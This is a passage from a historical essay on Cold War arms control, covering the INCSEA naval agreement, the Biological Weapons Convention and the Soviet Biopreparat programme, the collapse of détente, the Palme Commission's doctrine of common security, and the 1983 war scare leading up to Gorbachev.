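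The two navies sent complaints through the naval attachés in each capital, and their delegations met every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the first review, in May 1973, the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the American admiral, J.P. Weinel, told his furious Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral ordered breakfast and later told people how honest Weinel was. The meeting also extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

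Pedrozo gives the clearest measure of the results, a fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The end of the American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together, may explain some of the drop. In October 1973 nearly 150 Soviet and American warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The encounter was still tense, and some accounts say Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers.

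The agreement also survived the end of détente. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet ships and aircraft repeatedly harassed the USS *Harlan County* as it watched a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the American navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow might then declare the agreement broken, and that the review existed to deal with this kind of violation. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment, and its hosts pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary and a critic of détente, said that the agreement had "worked very well" and that both sides had changed practices the other complained about. The two navies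 still held their consultation in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

These rules had several advantages over the Basic Principles. A captain knew immediately when someone had broken them and could respond in kind the next day. Both navies lost ships and men to accidents, and neither needed harassment to win a war. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, noticed that Soviet admirals also valued dealing directly with the American navy because it set their service apart from the rest of the Soviet forces. The agreement was also modest, since it did not reduce either fleet or cover submarines trailing each other underwater.

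### A ban without inspectors

On 10 April 1972, six weeks before the naval agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Its preamble says the signatories are determined "for the sake of all mankind" to rule out the use of disease as a weapon. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines.

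The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were of little help, because a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory and use much the same equipment. Because the convention allowed work on germs for peaceful purposes, an observer would also have to judge what the scientists intended.

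Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up a large new weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence.

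Washington accepted the lack of inspections because it thought it was giving up little. Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, after officials advised him that such weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control succeeds when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its perceived military value and when political conditions make a ban workable. The first condition made the decision easy for Nixon's government, but Soviet military planners valued the weapons more highly.

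Veterans of the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They may have believed this or just found it convenient to say, but the convention gave them no way to check. It therefore could not provide the assurance that restraint required in the worked game.

### The collapse, 1974 to 1980

American opponents of détente began with trade. In 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, most of whom were Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson, whose conditions had shaped the test ban vote in 1963, and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, told a Senate committee in March 1974 that such trade barriers could destroy détente and raise the risk of nuclear war (JTA, *Kissinger; Dire Consequences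 if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR*, 1974). Congress passed the amendment anyway, President Gerald Ford signed it in January 1975, and Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States within days.

Jackson had used Kissinger's own strategy of linkage against him. Kissinger complains that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973, that Jackson kept raising his demands, and that by 1975 the figure had fallen by more than 60 percent. He doesn't mention that emigration rose again to about 51,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force, apparently because Moscow hoped to improve the chances of SALT II. Soviet leaders did respond to linkage, but more to the prospect of something they wanted than to threats over their internal affairs.

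SALT II was already late. In 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev had promised serious efforts to sign a permanent treaty on offensive weapons in 1974, according to the text published by the United Nations. The hardest problem was MIRVs, the multiple warheads that SALT I had not limited. In March 1974 Brezhnev offered to let the United States have 1,100 missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union 1,000. Kissinger asked for a much wider gap, and Brezhnev said agreeing to it would destroy him. The talks then stalled, partly because Soviet leaders doubted that Nixon would survive Watergate. Kissinger concedes that the Soviet Union later exceeded the 1,000 he had found intolerable.

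Ford met Brezhnev in Vladivostok in November 1974, three months after Nixon resigned. They agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported that December that Kissinger had warned Congress that a divisive debate would persuade Moscow that détente faced insurmountable difficulties in the United States. A divisive debate followed, and negotiators spent years arguing over American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. In March 1977 Carter, newly in office, proposed much deeper cuts, which Brezhnev rejected as a departure from what he had settled with Ford.

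Meanwhile the superpowers were backing opposite sides in Africa. When Portugal left Angola in November 1975, three movements were fighting for power. The Soviet Union armed one of them, and the CIA secretly funded the other two. South Africa invaded to stop the Soviet-backed movement, and Cuba sent thousands of troops to save it. Congress, determined to avoid another Vietnam, cut off the American funding, and the Soviet-backed movement won. In February 1976 Brezhnev told his party congress that Angola had been the victim of intervention by South Africa and "imperialist forces" (*Brezhnev in buoyant mood*). Research in the Cuban archives later indicated that Fidel Castro had sent the first troops without asking Moscow, but Washington saw the war as a Soviet operation with Cuban soldiers, and Ford stopped using the word détente during the 1976 election campaign.

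In July 1977 Somalia, a Soviet ally, invaded Ethiopia, whose new revolutionary government was also seeking Soviet help. Moscow changed sides, flew in huge quantities of weapons and supported more than ten thousand Cuban troops, who drove the Somalis out by March 1978. The Soviet Union was defending a country against invasion, and the Ethiopians did not then invade Somalia. But this was the second such airlift in under three years. In a June 1978 speech quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, Carter complained of "persistent and increasing military involvement" by the Soviet Union and Cuba in Africa. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, the desert region where the war took place.

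In Europe the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile, accurate missile with three warheads. It could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States, so the SALT limits did not apply to it. Soviet generals regarded it as overdue modernisation. West European governments wondered whether Washington would risk American cities to answer an attack by these missiles. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe and to offer negotiations on both sides' missiles.

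Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It lowered the overall ceiling on strategic missile launchers and bombers to 2,250 by the end of 1981 and limited missiles with multiple warheads to 1,200. Critics argued that it still left the Soviet Union with enough large, accurate missiles to threaten American silos. Late that summer, American officials announced that they had discovered a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The uproar delayed the Senate's hearings on the treaty by weeks before it emerged that Soviet troops had been there since 1962.

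On the same day as the NATO decision, a small group of Soviet leaders agreed to send troops into Afghanistan. A communist government had ruled there since 1978 and was losing a war against rebels. Soviet leaders suspected its leader, Hafizullah Amin, of turning towards the Americans. With new missiles on their way to Europe and the Senate unlikely to approve SALT II, they may have thought they had little left to lose in their relations with the United States. Soviet forces killed Amin in late December and installed a replacement. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

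### Who ended détente?

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate SALT I, argues in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that the two governments misunderstood each other's idea of détente and judged each other by standards they did not apply to themselves. Events in Egypt and Angola support his argument. American leaders considered it ordinary diplomacy to draw an ally away from Moscow but a breach of the rules when Moscow gained one, and Soviet leaders held the same double standard in reverse. But Garthoff overstates the role of misunderstanding. Brezhnev said publicly that the struggle would go on, and Kissinger told the Senate that he did not rely on Soviet compliance with the Basic Principles. Both men knew that they disagreed and found it useful not to settle the matter. Misperception also cannot explain Biopreparat, which was deliberate deception, whatever its staff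 believed about the Americans.

Conservatives such as those at the Heritage Foundation thought Moscow had used détente as cover for expansion. The African airlifts, the SS-20s and the secret germ programme fit this view. It is harder to reconcile with October 1973, when Soviet leaders accepted a humiliating rebuff and did not send troops, and with their loss of Egypt as an ally. Afghanistan is also a doubtful example, because the Politburo had turned down repeated Afghan requests for troops in spring 1979 and intervened only when it feared losing a government it already supported.

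Kissinger puts most of the blame on American politics. In his account, Vietnam turned Americans against foreign involvement, and Watergate left the president too weak either to reward the Soviet Union or to resist it. Liberals who hated Nixon then joined conservatives who opposed any agreement with communists. This explains the trade amendment and the vote on Angola well, but Kissinger is explaining the failure of his own policy, and he admits that he does not know why Moscow slowed the arms talks in the spring of 1974. American politics also does not account for the SS-20s in Europe or the Soviet troops in Kabul. Domestic opposition could stop the Senate from approving SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986, six years after Carter shelved it.

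## 1980 to 1982: the Palme Commission and the doctrine of common security

In September 1980, nine months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, politicians and diplomats from both sides of the Cold War met in Vienna to talk about disarmament, a subject their governments had almost stopped discussing. The group called itself the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, but it soon became known as the Palme Commission, after its chairman, Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden. In April 1982 it adopted a report that turned common security into a doctrine.

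### Brandt's suggestion and Bahr's paper

The idea for the commission came from Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. Hans Dahlgren, who was Palme's press secretary at the time, recalls in *Egon Bahr und die Idee der Gemeinsamen Sicherheit* that Brandt had been leading a commission on relations between rich and poor countries, with Palme as a member, and suggested that Palme follow it with one on security. Palme was free to take on the work because his party had lost power in 1976 and fallen 4,202 votes short of winning it back in 1979.

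Sweden belonged to neither alliance and had once considered building nuclear weapons itself. Swedish defence researchers concluded in 1955 that the country would be able to produce them (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012, *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*). Sweden gave up that option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it became one of the treaty's strongest supporters.

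Palme invited sixteen other members, who took part as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They included Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state until April 1980; David Owen, a former British foreign secretary; and Georgy Arbatov, the Soviet specialist on the United States, who sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983), the French edition of the report that the United Nations circulated, also lists a former Polish prime minister, Józef Cyrankiewicz, and politicians and diplomats from Nigeria, Mexico, India, Japan, Tanzania and Indonesia. The commission had no Chinese member, and its only French member, Jean-Marie Daillet, stopped taking part in January 1982.

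The commission met twelve times. In Moscow in June 1981, Palme talked with Brezhnev, and the members discussed disarmament with the deputy chief of the Soviet general staff. Jack Ruina and Mikhail Milstein, a retired Soviet general who advised the commission, opened a session on the ABM Treaty. Ruina had argued against missile defences to Soviet scientists in Udaipur in 1964. The commission ended the Moscow meeting by urging both superpowers to keep the treaty. That December several members went to Hiroshima, where they met survivors of the two atomic bombings.

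In Dahlgren's view, Egon Bahr had the most influence on the report of any member. He had been Brandt's closest aide, and the two had designed Ostpolitik, the West German policy of improving relations with the communist governments to the east. Bahr wrote one of the commission's 42 background papers, titled "Common Security", and the commission took its report's title and central idea from it. Dahlgren worked closely with Bahr and plainly admired him, but the commission's own list of papers confirms the title of Bahr's paper.

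Both the phrase and the reasoning had precedents. Niels Bohr had called for "common security" in 1944, and Schelling had written in 1960 about the interests that enemies share. But Schelling had used those interests to make deterrence safer, while Bahr and Palme wanted them to replace deterrence as the basis of peace.

### The argument for common security

The commission started from the premise that nobody could win a nuclear war. It estimated that the world held between 40,000 and 50,000 nuclear weapons, about 95 percent of them American or Soviet. In June 1982, Palme told the UN General Assembly that nuclear war would be so catastrophic that the notion of victory would lose its meaning (Palme 1982, *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme, chairman of the Independent Commission on Disarmament*). Some people argued that a country's losses might be terrible but still "acceptable". Palme asked who could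 decide that on behalf of other countries and unborn generations. He thought it was a moral and political question that military planners had no special authority to answer.

The commission thought that even a small nuclear war, in which a government planned to use a few weapons on a battlefield and then stop, would almost certainly spread. Keeping it small would require leaders to stay rational under intense pressure, their communications to keep working, and soldiers to keep obeying orders while their societies fell apart. Preparing to limit a nuclear war could itself be dangerous, because a rival might see the preparations as a plan to start one.

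Nobody has tested this prediction, and the commission stated it more confidently than the evidence allowed. But the commission's argument depends only on a weaker claim, that no government can count on a nuclear war staying small. The Cuban missile crisis supports the weaker claim, since neither leader fully controlled his own forces.

The commission added that no country could protect itself alone. No known technology could reliably stop nuclear missiles, so a country that built more weapons would be just as vulnerable as before. The security dilemma might even leave it worse off. In the extreme case, one rival might strike first because it believed that war was inevitable and that the balance would only get worse for it.

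McNamara had accepted nearly all of these claims in 1967 and concluded that the United States needed a force that could destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation. The commission concluded instead that the rivals needed common security, because it also believed that deterrence would eventually fail. A technical fault, a human error or a local war that drew in the superpowers could cause that failure, even if neither government wanted to attack.

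Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. The chance that it fails at least once is about 40 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. If the two sides halve the yearly risk, the chance over fifty years falls to about 22 percent. Hotlines and better safeguards could therefore greatly extend the expected time before a failure, but the cumulative risk keeps rising as long as some yearly risk remains. The commission called deterrence an expedient for this reason. The same arithmetic would apply to any arrangement that left the weapons in place, including an early stage of common security.

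Palme concluded from all this that even ideological opponents had to work together to prevent nuclear war, since they "can survive only together". The commission expected no real convergence between East and West, and wanted only to keep their conflicts from turning into wars or preparations for war.

### The six principles

The Palme Commission set out six principles that it wanted every country's security policy to follow.

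1. Every nation has a legitimate right to security. A government must therefore treat its rival's fear of attack as a problem to solve, whatever it thinks of the rival's political system. It could not adopt a strategy that worked only by keeping the other side afraid.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations. States could still defend themselves, and could defend a victim of aggression together under the UN Charter. But the commission wanted a stricter definition of self-defence, because governments used the term too freely to excuse attacks.
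3. Governments must show restraint. They should not seek advantage by piling up weapons, by negotiating without offering anything in return, or by using force.
4. Military superiority does not bring security. The two alliances should accept parity, though their forces need not be identical.
5. Common security requires cuts in the number of weapons and limits on their quality. Negotiators should begin with the weapons that each side fears most, since those are the likeliest to play a part in starting a war.
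6. Governments should not tie arms talks to political events elsewhere. An arms agreement has to benefit both sides, so neither should treat it as a reward for the other's good behaviour.

The principles about restraint and parity resemble the promises that Nixon and Brezhnev made in 1972, when they renounced "unilateral advantage" and accepted "equality". The two governments read those words so differently that each later accused the other of breaking its promises. The commission recognised part of this problem. It described parity as subjective as well as objective, and the figures it gave for the two strategic forces show why.

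| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles, June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine-launched missiles, June 1979 | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers, June 1979 | 574, about 220 of them in storage | 156 |
| Strategic warheads and bombs, 1982 | 9,400 | 8,000 |

The Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and the United States in bombers and warheads, so either could claim to be behind. The commission judged that the two forces were roughly equal overall. Palme told the UN that only the countries concerned could define parity, and only in negotiations, so any government that accepted the principle of parity had committed itself to talks.

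The talks in Vienna on troops in central Europe show how far that could go. Since 1973 the two alliances had agreed that each should have no more than 900,000 soldiers there, including 700,000 in ground forces. By 1982 they still disagreed by about 150,000 over how many were already there, and so over how far each side was from parity.

### What the commission proposed

The commission divided its proposals into steps for the next two years and steps for the next five. Palme told the UN that none of them required a government to give up its basic convictions, though the commission admitted that the programme went beyond what governments seemed willing to try. The main proposals were these:

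- The United States and the Soviet Union should keep the ABM Treaty, settle any remaining questions about SALT II, and then negotiate much lower and roughly equal limits on strategic weapons.
- They should reduce medium-range missiles in Europe to equal numbers, low enough for NATO to drop its plan to station new ones.
- Foreign ministers should finish the Vienna agreement on troops by the end of 1982.
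- The nuclear powers should ban all nuclear tests, and the superpowers should ban tests of weapons that attack satellites.
- European countries should create a zone free of chemical weapons, beginning in central Europe, with a few inspections at short notice.

The commission emphasized tests because they are unusually easy to observe. New weapons begin as ideas in many offices and laboratories, where nobody can reliably check whether a government has stopped work. But a prototype has to be tested in the field, and the rival can often observe the test.

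Its best-known proposal was a zone in central Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons. These were artillery shells, mines and short-range rockets with a range of up to about 150 kilometres, and both alliances kept many of them near the East-West border. In a war, enemy troops might soon capture them. Local commanders would therefore press for permission to fire them early, and a conventional war could become nuclear before political leaders had time to negotiate.

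As an example, the commission suggested a zone stretching 150 kilometres on each side of the border. Neither alliance could keep nuclear munitions there, build storage sites for them, prepare positions for nuclear mines or hold exercises that simulated nuclear operations. Special rules would apply to guns and missiles that could also use ordinary ammunition. Each side could demand a limited number of inspections on the other's territory. The zone would later extend along the whole line between the alliances.

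The commission proposed the zone as part of a wider agreement on equal conventional forces. NATO had put nuclear weapons in Europe partly because it believed the Warsaw Pact had stronger conventional forces, so it was unlikely to withdraw them while it believed this. Palme complained that people discussing the proposal overlooked the condition of equal conventional forces. The condition made the zone fairer to NATO but also tied it to the Vienna talks, which ended in 1989 without an agreement.

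The members disagreed about the zone. Arbatov added a note saying that both sides could quickly bring the weapons back, so the agreement would be hard to negotiate, have little military value and create a false sense of safety. He preferred deep cuts in all battlefield and medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe, or a complete ban. Bahr also wanted to go further, by removing nuclear weapons from every European country that had none of its own while keeping both alliances. The commission also opposed the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, because it might make nuclear war seem easier to fight. Vance, Owen and the Canadian diplomat Robert Ford dissented. They did not want to deploy it at that time, but they doubted that it would make any leader readier to start a nuclear war.

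Palme answered Arbatov's objection by saying that a zone with little military value would also carry little risk. He conceded that armies could bring the weapons back, but said that nobody moves nuclear weapons around like sacks of potatoes. This defence of a modest measure is reasonable, because an army that has to fetch its nuclear shells from 150 kilometres away cannot fire them in the first minutes of a border clash. Later in a crisis, however, trucks carrying warheads back into the zone might look like preparation for an attack, as the American alert had looked to Soviet leaders in October 1973.

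Palme became prime minister again in October 1982 and asked Bahr how to turn these ideas into policy. According to Dahlgren, this led to a bitter dispute in Sweden, where the conservative opposition accused Palme of letting a foreigner influence the country's foreign policy.

### How common security differs from other ideas

The French title of the UN edition means "collective security", which is a different and older idea. In a system of collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Under common security, two rivals are meant to change how they arm and behave so that neither has reason to attack, but there is no promise of joint defence if one does.

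| Idea | How a country tries to become safe | What it needs from its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Common security | It works with its rival to reduce the danger to both | Shared restraint, mostly through negotiation |
| Collective security | It joins others in a promise to resist any aggressor | Nothing, unless the rival attacks |
| Deterrence | It threatens retaliation | Belief in the threat, and enough caution to heed it |
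| Arms control | It agrees with its rival to limit certain weapons or their use | Compliance with each agreement |
| Unilateral disarmament | It gives up weapons without waiting for others | Nothing in advance, though it may hope for imitation |

The commission also wanted some collective security, but only for disputes between developing countries. It wanted to start with border disputes and then cover any dispute between these countries that threatened the peace. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree in advance to support UN action in such disputes, or at least not to veto it. The UN could then send observers and troops before fighting began, without deciding who was right. The commission left out disputes involving NATO or the Warsaw Pact because it expected the superpowers to block any plan that included those disputes. Collective security is hard to use against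 a great power, as Baruch had found in 1946, and Palme and Bahr wanted common security to address rivalry between great powers.

The commission used arms control as one of its main tools, but its ultimate aim was general and complete disarmament, whereas Schelling and Halperin could accept stable nuclear forces indefinitely. The commission's idea of security also included poverty and the cost of weapons. The world was spending about $650 billion a year on its armed forces, more than 5 percent of its income.

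Palme wrote in the report's introduction that the commission wanted balanced arms limits reached through negotiation and proposed no unilateral action. Some peace campaigners of the time, by contrast, called on countries to disarm alone. The commission also did not ask members of NATO or the Warsaw Pact to leave. Bahr thought the alliances were necessary for stability, and that Europeans could have common security only with the two leading powers.

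Common security also differs from the "security community" that the political scientist Karl Deutsch described in 1957. Deutsch was describing countries that had real assurance they would not fight each other, while the commission's doctrine was meant for countries that lacked this assurance and still had thousands of warheads pointed at each other. *Common Security* (Faeta, Schweizer and colleagues, 2025) says Deutsch's work probably influenced the commission.

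### The agreements that came first

The commission published its doctrine in 1982, so the doctrine cannot have caused the hotline agreement of 1963, the test ban, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the ABM Treaty of 1972 or either SALT agreement.

The Palme Commission largely drew general lessons from what the American and Soviet governments had already done. The two governments had acted for a mixture of reasons, including fear, cost and the hope of an advantage. The Commission praised the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the ABM Treaty, as an excellent model for future agreements, and thought that the 1972 rules for ships had helped to reduce tension between the navies. It also reported that both countries had kept the ABM Treaty for ten years. A year after that report, American satellites photographed the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

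The hotline shows that rivals can cooperate without believing in common security, so the earlier record can't establish that the doctrine made a difference. The doctrine may still be useful, but evidence of its influence would have to come from later leaders who acted on it when narrower self-interest favored a different choice. The obvious candidate is Mikhail Gorbachev, who referred to Palme's ideas.

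### Objections to the doctrine

In September 1983 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a conference to examine the doctrine critically. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) included papers by Bahr, Schelling, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, the senior Soviet party official Vadim Zagladin, and the economist Emma Rothschild, who had helped to draft the commission's report.

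The commission wanted to replace deterrence with a programme that itself depended on deterrence. The ABM Treaty, which the commission called indispensable, worked by keeping the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to retaliation. The commission's plan for strategic weapons led first to small, secure forces that could still strike back. Even Bahr's more radical proposal left the nuclear powers with weapons that could threaten or protect the countries around them.

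The commission's defence was that neither country could stop the other's missiles, whatever doctrine it followed, but both could choose to stop treating deterrence, the threat of mutual destruction, as the foundation of peace. This would have changed little in practice in 1982, because a supporter of deterrence could also have favoured the ABM Treaty, secure retaliatory forces and fewer weapons suited to a first strike. The main disagreement would have come much later, when both sides had small forces and had to decide whether to give those up too.

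That last step would be the hardest. Fifty hidden warheads hardly matter when each side has 9,000, but if both sides have promised to have none, fifty would give one of them a nuclear monopoly like the one the United States had in 1945. The commission accepted that perfect verification was impossible, and it did not explain how governments could disarm completely without it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that common security could soon replace deterrence, but it is much weaker against the commission's proposals for the years before that.

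A harsher criticism is that Palme and his colleagues took for granted that the Soviet Union wanted safety more than expansion. Palme said they had not tried to find out who was guilty of what, and the commission declined to say who was responsible for the arms race. This even-handedness allowed Vance and Arbatov to sign the same report, but it left out the question that mattered most to Western conservatives, who thought Moscow had used détente as cover for expansion. When Palme listed the wars of 1982 for the General Assembly, he said that Israel had invaded Lebanon but said only that there was fighting in Afghanistan. Readers who believed the Soviet Union was the main cause of the danger had reason to distrust a doctrine presented this way.

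The commission could answer that an ambitious government also wants to survive. Brezhnev did not need to be peaceful to fear a nuclear war, and parity and inspections would have protected the West if he had cheated. This answer is convincing for the hotline or for limits on missiles that satellites can count, but much less convincing for the principles on force and restraint, which a government could break in Africa or Afghanistan without risking its own destruction. A ruthless government might even exploit the other side's fear of war to make such gains, as in the game of Chicken.

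The commission also believed that a country would harm its own interests by breaking an agreement based on mutual interests. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme, which was running while the commission met, shows how wrong that could be. The commission did propose a new convention against secret military uses of molecular biology. But the Biological Weapons Convention had failed because a government with different priorities could break it with little chance of exposure. The inspections the commission wanted in central Europe would have been a better test of Soviet intentions, since a government planning a surprise attack would have had good reason to refuse them.

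The principle against linkage faced a more immediate political problem. Within days of the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter had asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II. Even if he had wanted to keep the treaty separate from the war, he could not have made two-thirds of the Senate do the same. Voters and legislators tend to judge an agreement partly by the other government that signs it, and they may reasonably doubt that a state that has just invaded its neighbour will keep its word.

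The commission replied that rivals most need to talk when tension is high. If a treaty reduces the danger of nuclear war, a country that abandons it to punish an invasion also puts itself at greater risk. But the commission conceded that arms talks could not get very far without wider political compromise. Its principle therefore makes more sense as advice not to tie arms talks to other disputes deliberately than as a claim that governments can keep those disputes from affecting the talks.

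Events soon after the invasion partly support that advice. The two navies held their yearly review in 1980, and both governments broadly kept to the limits of SALT II without ratifying it. The Reagan administration opened talks with Moscow on medium-range missiles in November 1981 and on strategic weapons in June 1982. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when both sets of talks began. Leaders could keep to old limits and start negotiations on their own authority, but an American president still needed the Senate's approval for a new treaty.

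## 1983 to 2026: from the war scare to the INF Treaty, and the end of the treaties

Both sets of talks had stopped by the end of 1983. In March of that year Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he asked American scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His government named the programme the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. Reagan saw the plan as a way out of mutual vulnerability. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, said publicly that it was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. By the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, a shield is most useful to the side that strikes first.

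On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan called it a crime against humanity. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) quotes the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, who told the East German secret police later that month that Soviet officers had been sure it was a spy plane and would not have fired if they had known it carried passengers. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November the first of NATO's new missiles arrived in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles.

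### The dispute over Able Archer

In the exercise Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the Soviet army attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, a few nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe failed to stop it, and NATO then launched an all-out nuclear attack. Many writers have since claimed that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for a real attack and came close to striking first.

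The best evidence for a serious scare is a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the White House. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the report after a twelve-year effort to get it released. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It found that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. Soviet forces had also grounded all flights except intelligence flights for a week, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

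Parts of the exercise could have alarmed an observer. American forces flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence in the manoeuvres leading up to it, and some crews taxied their aircraft out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Leonard Perroots, chief of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to put Western forces on higher alert in response. The board thought he had chosen correctly by instinct, since nobody had told him how worried Moscow might be.

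Miles replies that the claim of a near-war depends mainly on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Gordievsky remembered telegrams from Moscow about a possible countdown to war, and he connected them with RYaN, a Soviet bloc project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none links it to Able Archer. According to Miles, the project was nowhere near operational in 1983. Soviet officials left the exercise out of otherwise candid memoirs, and several remembered the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous moment of the decade. Andropov had said privately in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

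Miles's evidence is about what Soviet leaders believed, while the board's is about the actions of Soviet forces. Commanders can raise their readiness as a precaution without anyone in the Kremlin planning to attack. The board admitted that it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were, and the most important Soviet files are still closed. On present evidence, Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a first strike. The episode was still dangerous, because if Perroots had matched the Soviet alert, commanders on each side would have seen the other getting ready for war.

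### Reagan's two views of the Soviet Union

Whatever Soviet leaders felt, Reagan began to think they might be afraid of the United States, a possibility Dean Acheson had dismissed in 1949. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended it. Jones and colleagues also report that he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. In June 1984, after the CIA's director sent him a list of Soviet military preparations, he called the events "really scary". According to the National Security Archive, he wrote that perhaps the Soviets were "scared of us" and that he would like to explore this with them face to face.

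On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech on relations with Moscow (Reagan Library 1984). He accused the Soviet Union of invading Afghanistan, exploiting local wars and breaking arms agreements, and said the United States was in "a long-term competition" with it. He also said the two countries had never fought each other, and their common enemies were "poverty, disease, and above all, war". He quoted Kennedy's American University speech, and ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and talking about their children.

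Reagan wrote in his diary on the evening of the speech that he and his staff had crafted it to counter Soviet propaganda that the Americans were insincere about peace, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the speech as propaganda.

Reagan opposed nuclear war before the 1983 war scare. In November 1981 he proposed abolishing both sides' medium-range missiles, and in a radio address in April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. After 1983 he also treated Soviet fear as a problem the United States should address, which is close to the Palme Commission's first principle. But he kept SDI, the programme that Soviet leaders said worried them most.

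Andropov died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, succeeded Chernenko and met Reagan in Geneva that November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit, the American diplomat Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry negotiated the joint statement until about six in the morning on the last day. The two leaders agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither would seek military superiority.

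The rest of the statement (Reagan Library, 1985) was much more cautious. The governments promised to speed up their arms talks and supported the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals, "appropriately applied", but didn't define that phrase. They agreed only to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk, and acknowledged that serious differences remained.

### From the Palme Commission to Gorbachev

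The idea of common security could have reached Gorbachev in several ways. Georgy Arbatov, who had sat on the Palme Commission, advised him and accompanied him to Geneva. Willy Brandt, who had suggested the commission and whose party was still close to Egon Bahr's ideas, visited Gorbachev in Moscow in May 1985. Brandt, Bahr and Palme were all social democrats, and on 25 February 1986 Gorbachev told the Communist Party congress that it would be useful to look at social democrats' views without prejudice.

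The same congress report contains the closest match to the commission's doctrine. The table compares the report's Russian text, published by the Gorbachev Foundation (1986), with the commission's 1982 positions.

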